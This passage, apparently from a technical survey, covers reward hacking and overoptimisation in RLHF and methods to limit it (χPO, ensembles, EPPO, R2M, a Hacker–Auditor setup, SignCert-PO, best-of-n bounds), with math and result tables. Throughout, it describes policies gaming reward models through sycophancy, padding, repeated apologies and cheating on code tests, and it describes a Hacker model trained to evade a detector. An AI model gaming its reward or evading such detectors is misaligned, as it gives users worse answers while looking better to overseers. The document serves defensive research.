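Equivalently, 1 + χ² equals the average of w over the new policy's answers, which researchers call the coverage coefficient, C. It is high when the new policy relies on answers that the reference policy rarely writes. In the example, C is about 101.

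The χ² divergence limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Let e be the error on an answer. Then

average of |e| under π ≤ √((1 + χ²) · average of e² under π_ref)

The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average of |e| under π equals the average of w·|e| under π_ref, which is at most the square root of the product of the averages of w² and e² under π_ref. The average of w² under π_ref is 1 + χ².

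In the example, the mean squared error under the reference policy is 20²/1,000,000, or 0.0004. The bound is √(101 × 0.0004), about 0.201, and the actual error is 0.2. Another policy could also move 0.08 nats by writing the higher-scoring half of ordinary answers 70% of the time instead of 50%. Its χ² divergence would be 0.16, and its average error couldn't exceed 0.022. The bound for the first policy is about nine times larger, even though both have the same KL divergence.

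### χPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, used a version of this inequality to design a training method. Their version concerns errors in the difference between two answers' rewards, because comparisons provide information only about that difference. Subtracting a χ² penalty is a form of pessimism, which means crediting an answer with less reward when its reward estimate is uncertain.

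One of their examples shows how the penalties differ. A prompt has a safe answer worth 0.5, which the reference policy gives half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. All remaining answers are worth 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears, in which case the data can't show which one is good. Suppose the reward model then gives the high score to the wrong one. The table compares the best policy for that mistaken reward under a KL penalty and under Huang and colleagues' penalty, which adds half the χ² divergence to the KL divergence.

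| η | KL penalty: safe / overrated answer | True reward | χ² and KL penalty: safe / overrated answer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% / 0.2% | 0.37 | 62% / 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.15 | 94% / 3% | 0.47 | 87% / 0.2% | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 4% / 96% | 0.02 | 99% / 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0% / 100% | 0.00 | 98% / 2% | 0.49 |

In this example, the KL penalty works well at η = 0.15 and fails completely at 0.05. If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL penalty lets an answer become up to about exp(R/η) times more probable, while the combined penalty limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/η. For R = 1 and η = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21. Huang and colleagues also constructed a more complicated example in which the KL penalty fails for every choice of η.

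This caution can also lower the true reward. If the reward model had picked the right rare answer, the KL penalty at η = 0.05 would have given a true reward of 0.98, while the combined penalty would still have given only 0.50. A penalty on distance is the same whether a rare answer is excellent or the reward model overrates it.

The training method, χPO, is a small change to DPO. DPO uses log w to measure how far an answer's probability has moved, while χPO uses w + log w and also caps the margin between the two answers in a pair. The w term comes from the χ² part of the penalty. The log w term comes from the KL part, which keeps every answer's probability above zero so that the reward can still be written in terms of the policy.

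Huang and colleagues proved that χPO's shortfall against any other policy is, up to constant factors, at most

√(C · ε²) + ηC + ε²/η

Here C is the other policy's coverage coefficient and ε² is the reward's mean squared error under the reference policy. The second term comes from too much caution, and the third comes from overoptimisation. For ε = 0.1 and C = 4, both terms equal 0.2 at η = 0.05. Doubling η changes the second term to 0.4 and the third to 0.1.

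The guarantee means χPO can do about as well as any policy whose answers the comparison data cover well. DPO's corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. Both results assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can be circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no method can get a guarantee like χPO's from a fixed set of comparisons.

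Huang and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged how often each policy's summaries beat a baseline.

| η | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

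At DPO's usual settings (first row), the difference is well within the random variation between runs. χPO tolerates bad settings better than DPO, though it still lost 8 points after four passes at η = 0.05. At the same η, χPO stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty overall. The experiment covers one small model and one task.

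### χ² penalties with a separate reward

*Correlated Proxies* applies the χ² divergence to reinforcement learning with a separate proxy reward. Its starting point is the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards on the reference policy's behaviour. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, the paper proves that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

For example, if r = 0.8, the proxy gain is 1.5 and the χ² divergence is 4, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If r is 0.6 instead, the lower bound is negative, so the true reward may have fallen.

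The paper also changes the penalty to compare occupancy measures, which describe the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes there, instead of the choices it makes at each step. An agent that acts in many steps can make nearly the same choices as the reference policy at each step and still reach very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, comparing occupancy measures is the same as comparing distributions over answers.

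The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Penalty | Language model (RLHF) | Glucose control (thousands) | Traffic control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −1.33 |
| χ² on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −1.29 |
| KL on situations and actions | same as on actions | −48.9 | −1.25 |
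| χ² on situations and actions | same as on actions | −47.6 | −1.15 |
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 | −2.28 |

In glucose control, almost all the improvement came from comparing situations as well as actions, and the choice between χ² and KL made little difference. For the language model, χ² beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the spread of 0.27 between the KL runs. The χ² results were more consistent. The researchers also found that a policy could hack the larger reward model that served as the true reward, so that model's score is also only a proxy for quality.

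A 2026 comparison extends this work. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. Such a reward is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a component uncorrelated with it. In the worst case, that component falls as far as the χ² divergence allows, which gives

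true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

With the numbers from the earlier example, the guaranteed gain rises slightly, from 0.375 to 0.41.

Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method in five environments, including RLHF with a proxy built on a 70-million-parameter language model and a true reward from one with 8 billion. Their policies did better than those of *Correlated Proxies* on the worst-case reward and about as well on the true reward. In RLHF, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case reward than their method. The true reward is the fairer comparison, because their method optimises the worst-case reward.

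They also found that the original experiments had estimated the χ² divergence poorly. In longer tasks, a second network estimates how much more often the new policy reaches a situation than the reference policy does, and the earlier researchers had not trained that network long enough. Training it longer kept the policy out of unfamiliar situations more reliably, with no change to the penalty.

### A penalty on signals inside the network

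KL and χ² penalties restrict the answers a policy can give. Miao and colleagues argue that this restriction also blocks useful changes. Their method, EPPO, instead penalises a change inside the network.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. Miao and colleagues define the energy of a list as the sum of its absolute values, so (3, −1, 2) has an energy of 6. A layer's energy loss is the energy of its input minus the energy of its output, averaged over the tokens of an answer. In the models they tested, the energy loss of the final layer rose gradually during PPO, and it rose most on answers that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking. GPT-4 based its labels on a list of known habits, such as redundancy and excessive caution, and people agreed with them more than 95% of the time.

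EPPO subtracts a penalty from each answer's reward:

r̂(x, y) − λ · |energy loss of the policy − energy loss of the reference policy|

Both energy losses refer to the final layer, and λ sets the strength.

To explain why energy loss should track hacking, Miao and colleagues point out that hacked answers often follow a generic pattern and depend little on the prompt. They prove an upper limit on the mutual information between prompt and answer, which measures how much the answer depends on the prompt:

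mutual information ≤ average of (ΔE + α)² / (2σ²) + constant

Here ΔE is the energy loss for a prompt, α is the average output energy minus the average input energy, and σ is a positive constant. A higher energy loss lowers the limit when ΔE is below −α and raises it when ΔE is above −α, where Miao and colleagues say the effect is an open question.

This is weak support, because the limit on how much answers depend on the prompt can fall without the actual dependence falling. Also, by these definitions, −α is the average energy loss, so the average in the formula is the variance of ΔE. If training raised the energy loss equally for every prompt, the limit would not change. The measurements are more convincing, because in three models, answers depended less on the preceding conversation when energy loss had risen too far.

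Miao and colleagues compared EPPO with other methods by having GPT-4 judge each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. The table shows EPPO's wins, ties and losses.

| Model and opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | General instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain PPO | 76 / 17 / 7% | 78 / 12 / 10% | 68 / 20 / 12% | 66 / 21 / 13% |
| Llama 3 8B, PPO with KL penalty | 59 / 30 / 11% | 46 / 33 / 21% | 51 / 29 / 20% | 57 / 25 / 18% |
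| Mistral 7B, PPO with KL penalty | 38 / 36 / 26% | 36 / 30 / 34% | 41 / 38 / 21% | 49 / 30 / 21% |

EPPO clearly beat the KL penalty on Llama 3, but its advantage on Mistral was smaller, and the harmlessness results were almost even. A penalty on answer length did not fully prevent the late decline in win rate, because length doesn't capture habits such as excessive caution.

GPT-4 supplied both the hacking labels and most of the quality judgements, so a bias in GPT-4 could affect both. Miao and colleagues also used people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges to check the results. Training against the signal could also keep energy loss normal without removing the behaviour it was meant to reveal.

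### Choosing a stopping point without the true reward

With all of these methods, the developer must choose a penalty strength, a stopping point or both. Theory helps only a little with this choice. In χPO's guarantee, the best η depends on the coverage coefficient of a better policy that the developer hasn't found, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose η from data.

The bound in *Correlated Proxies* is easier to use, because r concerns only the reference policy's behaviour. A developer can collect human ratings for a sample of the reference policy's answers, estimate r, and compute the bound at each stage of training. If the bound is positive and the estimate of r is accurate, the true reward has risen. The true reward may also have risen when the bound is negative, so stopping there may miss some of the possible gain.

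Liu, Sun and Zheng instead trained policies with several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case reward. This method doesn't need the true reward, but its guarantee depends on the assumed r. If the developer assumes a correlation of 0.4 and the real one is 0.2, the true reward can be lower than the calculated worst case.

A simpler method is to limit the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on this divergence, so a developer who has found where the score peaks can stop later runs at the same point. The limit does not carry over to another reward model or training method.

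The most direct substitute for measuring the true reward is to save the policy at intervals and have a judge compare its answers with the starting model's, as Miao and colleagues did with GPT-4. The judge needs to be independent of the reward model, since a judge with the same biases would also give high scores to answers that exploit them. Language models are cheap enough to use as judges for every saved version, and people can then check the best few.

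When the judges can't tell which of two versions is better, the earlier one is usually the safer choice. In the reinforcement-learning example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, true quality peaks at about 20 nats. Stopping at 5 nats gives 85% of the maximum gain, while continuing to 80 nats gives 62%.

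## Making reward models harder to exploit

Penalties on a policy's distance from its starting model limit how much it can exploit a reward model, but they don't correct the reward model's errors. Developers can address those errors by comparing the scores of several reward models, training a reward model to ignore misleading features, retraining it as the policy changes, or discounting the scores that look least reliable.

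### Ensembles

Reward models trained from different random starting points make partly different mistakes. If one overrates an answer, the others will usually give it an ordinary score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores of such a group, called an ensemble. The policy can optimise the mean score, the minimum score, or the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

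The table applies these rules to three answers, each scored by three reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 0.5, 1.0, 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Bad answer that all three overrate | 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.99 |

In the middle row, the scores differ from their mean by −2, −1.5 and 3.5. The average of the squared differences is 6.17, and the penalty is half of that. The mean ranks this bad answer above the good one, while the minimum and the penalised mean rank it below. All three rules rank the answer in the last row first, because the reward models give it similar scores.

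Comparing scores across reward models makes sense only if the models use the same zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not set. One reward model could score every answer to a prompt 3 points lower than the others do, and its score would then always be the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

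Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' synthetic design. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies in their main experiments had 44 million. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds. To imitate disagreement among human labellers, they also repeated the experiments with 25% of the labels reversed.

For best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold score was higher than the average for single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined under the minimum or the penalised mean, but it did decline under the plain mean when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation, but Coste and colleagues had to add a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to prevent it. With a single reward model they needed a weight of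 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

With noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble members' scores, a measure of their disagreement, grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% when it optimised the penalised mean. A policy trained on the mean therefore drifts towards answers that some members overrate.

### Errors that ensemble members share

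Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model for each task. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained network with ensembles whose members did not.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but when used to pick the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners more than half the time. For best-of-n summaries at the largest size, the average single reward model achieved a win rate of 85.3% over the starting model, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

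Reinforcement learning exposed errors that none of the ensembles corrected. When the policy was trained for helpful dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the comparison data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. In each case, all the ensemble members gave the change a higher reward.

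A short calculation shows why adding members can't solve this problem. Suppose each member's error has variance 1, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of k members is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

If the errors of the reward models in an ensemble are independent, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.2 times that of a single model. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five reduces it only to 0.68, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.6. Pretraining the models separately lowers the correlation, but they still learn from the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles are known to underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

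The amount of hacking found depended on the judge. The main judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Judging with Google's PaLM-2, which was not trained on those comparisons, revealed more cases in which further optimisation made answers worse. Coste and colleagues' results likewise depend on their gold model. Neither paper used people to judge the optimised answers, so the measured gains don't show how much human approval would rise.

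Running five full reward models also takes a lot of memory and compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one network that has three output layers, which reduced overoptimisation compared with ordinary PPO, again as measured by a larger reward model. A review of such methods in *UMM-RM* (2025) reports better protection from ensembles whose members share a network but each add a small set of trainable weights. Another option is to average the weights of several reward models into one. These methods save memory, but they give up the separate pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

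### Teaching the reward model to ignore false cues

Errors shared by all members of a reward model ensemble often come from the comparison data, so developers can change the data. In 2024, Tianqi Liu, Wei Xiong and colleagues introduced RRM, which separates preferences that depend on the prompt from those that don't. In ordinary data, both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so a reward model can predict many choices from length or layout without checking whether the answer fits the prompt.

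RRM adds pairs to the training data that contain answers to other prompts. For example, a pair for a question about cooking rice might contain a short answer about rice and a long, neatly formatted answer about tax. The rice answer is labeled as better, so a reward model that relies on length gets this pair wrong. If both answers belong to other prompts, the pair is labeled a tie, so it doesn't train the reward model to prefer the longer one. The extra pairs need no new human labels.

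This weakens cues that have nothing to do with the prompt. It should help less against sycophancy, because an answer that agrees with the user's mistaken claim is closely related to the prompt.

InfoRM, an earlier method by Miao and colleagues (2024), changes what the reward model can store about an answer. It uses an information bottleneck, a training objective that in its general form is:

maximise (information about the human choice) − γ · (information about the text)

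The reward model computes its score from a compressed representation of the text. Keeping a feature in that representation incurs a penalty of γ per bit, so a feature is worth keeping only if it improves predictions by more than its penalty.

Answer length is one feature this could remove. In the WebGPT comparisons that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. Recording which answer is longer takes about 1 bit but gives only about 0.01 bits of information about the choice. Another one-bit feature that identifies the winner 73% of the time gives about 0.16 bits. Any γ between those two values would remove length and keep the better feature. In the generated dialogues, where the longer answer won 63.1% of the time, length gives about 0.05 bits, so it is harder to remove. The bottleneck keeps any feature that predicts choices well enough, even one that accompanies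 quality without causing it.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

In iterated RLHF, developers periodically pause training, collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers, and retrain the reward model before continuing. This is meant to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit.

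They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round, and that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k take the policy a total distance d. Each round then contributes (d/k) · [α − β log(d/k)] to the true reward, and k rounds together give:

R = d(α − β log d) + β·d·log k

The first term is the gain from a single round of length d, and the second is the extra gain from relabelling. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, as in the earlier example, a single round peaks at d = 4.5 with a gain of 1.8. Covering the same distance in two rounds raises the gain to 3.0, and four rounds raise it to 4.3. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 1.2 but requires twice as many batches of labels.

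The formula can't hold for every number of rounds, because the gain would grow without limit while the policy moved the same total distance. This happens because the law's slope is infinite at d = 0, which greatly overstates the gain from very short rounds. If log(1 + d) replaces log d, the gain approaches αd, or 4.5 in this example, as the number of rounds increases. Gao and colleagues expected their result to fail beyond some number of rounds. They also noted that relabelling affects only the β term, so it does not recover losses already reflected in α, such as those from random noise in the scores.

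*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested repeated rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback, and found that the gains shrank, levelling off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues' calculation doesn't account for these failures, because it treats each round as a fresh start from wherever the last one ended. Because the feedback was simulated, the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when labellers make systematic mistakes.

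### R2M and the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step without collecting new labels. R2M also gives the reward model the policy's internal states, the lists of numbers the policy computes while processing an answer.

In R2M, the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, eight in the dialogue experiments. The reward model condenses each answer into a vector, and an added attention layer combines that vector with information from the policy's last layer. The combined vector's weight starts at zero and rises during training to at most 30% or 40%, depending on the model. After the policy update, R2M trains the attention layer and the output layer on a new comparison between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. Scores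 tend to bunch together late in training, so an extra loss widens the gaps between them. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, which limits the compute needed.

The main baseline was RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers in its group. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer and the win rate is corrected for length.

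| Training method | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% |
| RLOO with a fixed reward model | 28.4% |
| RLOO, with only the reward model's output layer updated | 31.0% |
| R2M, with random noise in place of the policy's states | 25.4% |
| R2M, trained only to widen score gaps | 31.5% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

Replacing the policy's states with noise gave worse results than plain RLOO, so the states clearly contribute. But when R2M was trained only to widen score gaps, it still achieved half of its total improvement over RLOO, so wider gaps may explain much of the gain. With GPT-4 as judge, R2M raised the win rate on Reddit summaries from 75.3% to 81.6%.

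The paper illustrates overoptimisation with a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, which led the policy to keep apologising until training collapsed. R2M is meant to solve this problem, but the paper does not show that it does so in this case. R2M's updates could make such an error worse. If an apology gets the highest score in its group, R2M labels it the winner and trains the reward model to keep preferring it.

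The policy's states might counteract this, because they differ between hacked and normal answers. Huang, Xia and colleagues found that the states had an average similarity of 0.67 among hacked answers and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. Hacked answers are therefore recognisable in principle, but the reward model would still need some signal that they are bad. The paper also proves that the upper bound on R2M's error is lower than the bound for an ordinary reward model, though this doesn't guarantee that the error itself is lower.

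Language models made all the quality judgements, using benchmarks. They preferred R2M's finished policies, but this doesn't show that people would, or that R2M prevents quality from falling if training continues. R2M's policies moved further from the reference policy than RLOO's did and received higher rewards, which one would expect from either better training or more successful hacking.

### Training a detector against a hacker

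*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) deliberately searches for exploits by training two models against a fixed reward model. The Hacker is a policy that learns to get high scores. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal vector for an answer and estimates the probability A that the answer is genuinely good. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects it, so it has to find exploits that are harder to recognise, and the Auditor then learns from those.

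The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Preferred answers from the comparison data serve as the genuine ones. High-scoring Hacker answers are not necessarily exploits, so each receives a suspicion score:

S = (1 − C) · G

G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether, inside the reward model, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. Suppose the rejected, preferred and Hacker answers score 1, 2 and 4, so G = 2. If C = 0.9, S is 0.2 and the Hacker's answer resembles a real improvement. If C = 0.1, S is 1.8 and the answer is a likely exploit.

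Ordinary RLHF then begins with a new policy and a fixed Auditor. The reward becomes r̂ · A^γ, where r̂ is the reward model's score and A is the Auditor's estimate. The best γ was 2 for sycophancy and length, and 3 for cheating on code. In one test, the Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits with equally high scores. With γ = 2, these estimates would reduce a score of 4 to 3.2 for a genuine answer and 0.18 for an exploit. The formula works only with positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a number between 0 and 1 raises it.

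The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The ensemble here averaged its members' scores, which is the least cautious way to combine them.

| Method | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on code | Code passing held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
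| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

InfoRM and the ensemble reduced sycophancy but lost much of PPO's gain in helpfulness, while the Auditor kept almost all of it. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers helped less than using the Auditor, so the benefit doesn't come only from the extra data. Even with the Auditor, cheating on code remained far more common than in the starting model.

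The protection also depends on which exploits the Hacker practised. In a separate comparison, an Auditor trained on code reduced cheating from 61.3% to 19.6%, while one trained on sycophancy reduced it only to 48.2%. The Auditor could therefore miss unfamiliar kinds of exploits.

Beigi and colleagues measured quality with benchmarks and language models. Held-out tests are strong evidence that code works, at least for the cases they cover. The sycophancy benchmark also has a clear standard, because it tests whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. But they used GPT-4 to identify cheating and GPT-4o to compare overall quality, so the results would not show exploits that those models also miss. They acknowledge that the method may miss failures that come from the preference data. If people had approved convincing but wrong answers, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiments,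 an Auditor trained on those approvals would be unlikely to flag similar answers.

### Advantage sign robustness

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms score a group of answers and compute each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. An error that changes the sign therefore makes the policy learn the opposite of what it should. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) estimate how easily each answer's sign could flip.

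A reward model usually ends with a weighted sum of features, w · h + b, where h describes the answer and w contains the weights. If h̄ is the group's average feature vector, the advantage is w · (h − h̄). Changing w by a vector of length τ can change this by at most τ times the length of h − h̄. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore:

Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − h̄‖

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the assumed size of the error in w. Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above average, and their features lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the group's average, so their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training still reinforces the more typical answer but suppresses the unusual one. This resembles using an ensemble of all the reward models whose final weights lie close to w, without having to train them.

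The method can be quite aggressive. It sets ε from the values of Δ in each batch. In one set of experiments, ε was the 40th percentile, so training reversed the direction of the update for 40% of the answers.

The baseline was Dr.GRPO, the same group-based algorithm without the multiplier. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat reference answers. The ensemble used the mean minus a variance penalty. AdvPO and BSPO are two other defences against overoptimisation.

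| Task and policy | Starting model | Dr.GRPO | Ensemble | Better of AdvPO and BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
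| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings, but several of its leads were small compared with the variation between runs. On summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, it did no better than Dr.GRPO. The ensemble did worse than Dr.GRPO on every summary task and better on both instruction tasks. It used smaller reward models than the other methods to keep the total size comparable, but using larger ones did not help with Pythia 1B.

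Ono and colleagues also compared SignCert-PO with perfect early stopping. On summaries with Pythia 1B, Dr.GRPO's true reward, measured by the gold model, peaked at a distance of about 100 nats and then fell. SignCert-PO finished above that peak while moving a shorter distance, so it did more than end training at the right time. It still needed a KL penalty, because both methods collapsed when the penalty was very weak. Its advantage over Dr.GRPO was largest when the reward model had little comparison data. It added almost nothing to training time.

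The method addresses uncertainty in the final weights, w, so it can miss an error when the reward model's uncertainty is low. If padding gives an answer a very high score, that answer may still outscore the others under any plausible change in w.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the smaller policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the larger ones. These judges can show that a policy has exploited errors specific to its reward model, but not errors that the judges share with that reward model. Ono and colleagues also used the judges' win rates to choose the settings for every method. A developer with no better judge than the reward model would have to choose ε and the KL penalty without those win rates, and the results don't show how well SignCert-PO would then perform.

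## Reward hacking in best-of-n sampling, without any training

Best-of-n sampling never changes the language model's weights, so the model can't learn to exploit the reward model. Extra samples can still lower quality, because they make it more likely that the selected answer is one the reward model overrates.

Suppose a language model answers a prompt correctly one time in ten. The reward model gives every correct answer a score of 1 and every wrong answer a score of 0, except for one wrong answer that it scores 1.01. The language model writes this overrated answer once in 10,000 samples on average. Best-of-n returns a correct answer if the n samples include at least one correct answer and don't include the overrated one. The chance of this is 10% with one sample, 65% with 10 and 99% with 65. After that, more samples mainly raise the chance of drawing the overrated answer, and accuracy falls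 to 67% at n = 4,000 and 37% at n = 10,000.

Something similar happens with real models. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had the language model Mistral 7B write 8,192 answers to each of a set of grade-school math problems, then used a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project to choose among them. The chosen answers were correct 12% less often than answers picked at random.

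### How the best n depends on the reward model's error

Huang and colleagues, whose first author also led the work on χPO, proved a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a better policy. As in χPO's guarantee, ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers, and C is the better policy's coverage coefficient. With rewards between 0 and 1, and n not too small, the shortfall in average true reward is, up to constant factors, at most

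C · log(1/ε) / n + √n · ε

The first term reflects the difficulty of finding good answers. With n samples, best-of-n can reliably find answers that the better policy makes up to about n / log(1/ε) times more probable than the model being sampled does. Answers above that ratio make up at most a fraction C · log(1/ε) / n of the better policy's output, by the definition of C.

The second term reflects the reward model's errors. Choosing the best of n answers raises the probability of any answer by at most a factor of n, so the coverage coefficient of best-of-n is at most n. The χ² inequality used to design χPO then bounds the average error on the selected answers by √n · ε.

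In the example above, ε is about 0.01, and a policy that always answers correctly has C = 10. The table compares the actual results to the bound with its constants set to one.

| Answers sampled (n) | Search term | Error term | Bound on the shortfall | Actual shortfall in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

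The bound is lowest near n = 440, while accuracy in the example peaks at about n = 65. The bound covers the worst case for any given C and ε, and its true constants are unknown, so it shows how the trade-off works, but a developer can't use it to choose n.

The error term describes losses that can actually occur. At n = 400, a reward model could overrate one kind of answer by 0.2 points and still have ε = 0.01, if that kind of answer appears on average only once in 400 samples. Best-of-400 would include at least one such answer 63% of the time. At larger n, a rarer answer with a larger error can cause a larger loss for the same ε. Huang and colleagues proved that, for any n above a small minimum, there are cases where best-of-n falls short by about √n · ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

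In best-of-n sampling, n sets both how widely the method searches and how strongly the reward model's score determines the result. The search should be wide when good answers are rare, but the score's influence should be limited when the score is unreliable. A developer who samples more to find a rare good answer also puts more trust in the highest scores. The best n also differs between prompts.

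With the best choice of n, the shortfall that best-of-n can guarantee shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^(2/3), so reducing the reward model's error to an eighth reduces the guaranteed shortfall to a quarter. The lowest shortfall that any method can guarantee is proportional to √C · ε, so it would fall to an eighth. Huang and colleagues showed that best-of-n can't achieve this lower shortfall in general, because for every n there is some problem on which it falls short by about ε^(2/3).

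The bound for best-of-n is much tighter if the better policy never makes any answer more than C times as probable as the base model does. The search term then shrinks exponentially, as e^(−n/C). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound falls to about 0.08 at n = 46. The example satisfies this condition, because a policy that always answers correctly can make every correct answer exactly ten times as probable. The same holds for any task where answers are either right or wrong, which includes most of the benchmarks below.

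### Rejection sampling with a limit on selection

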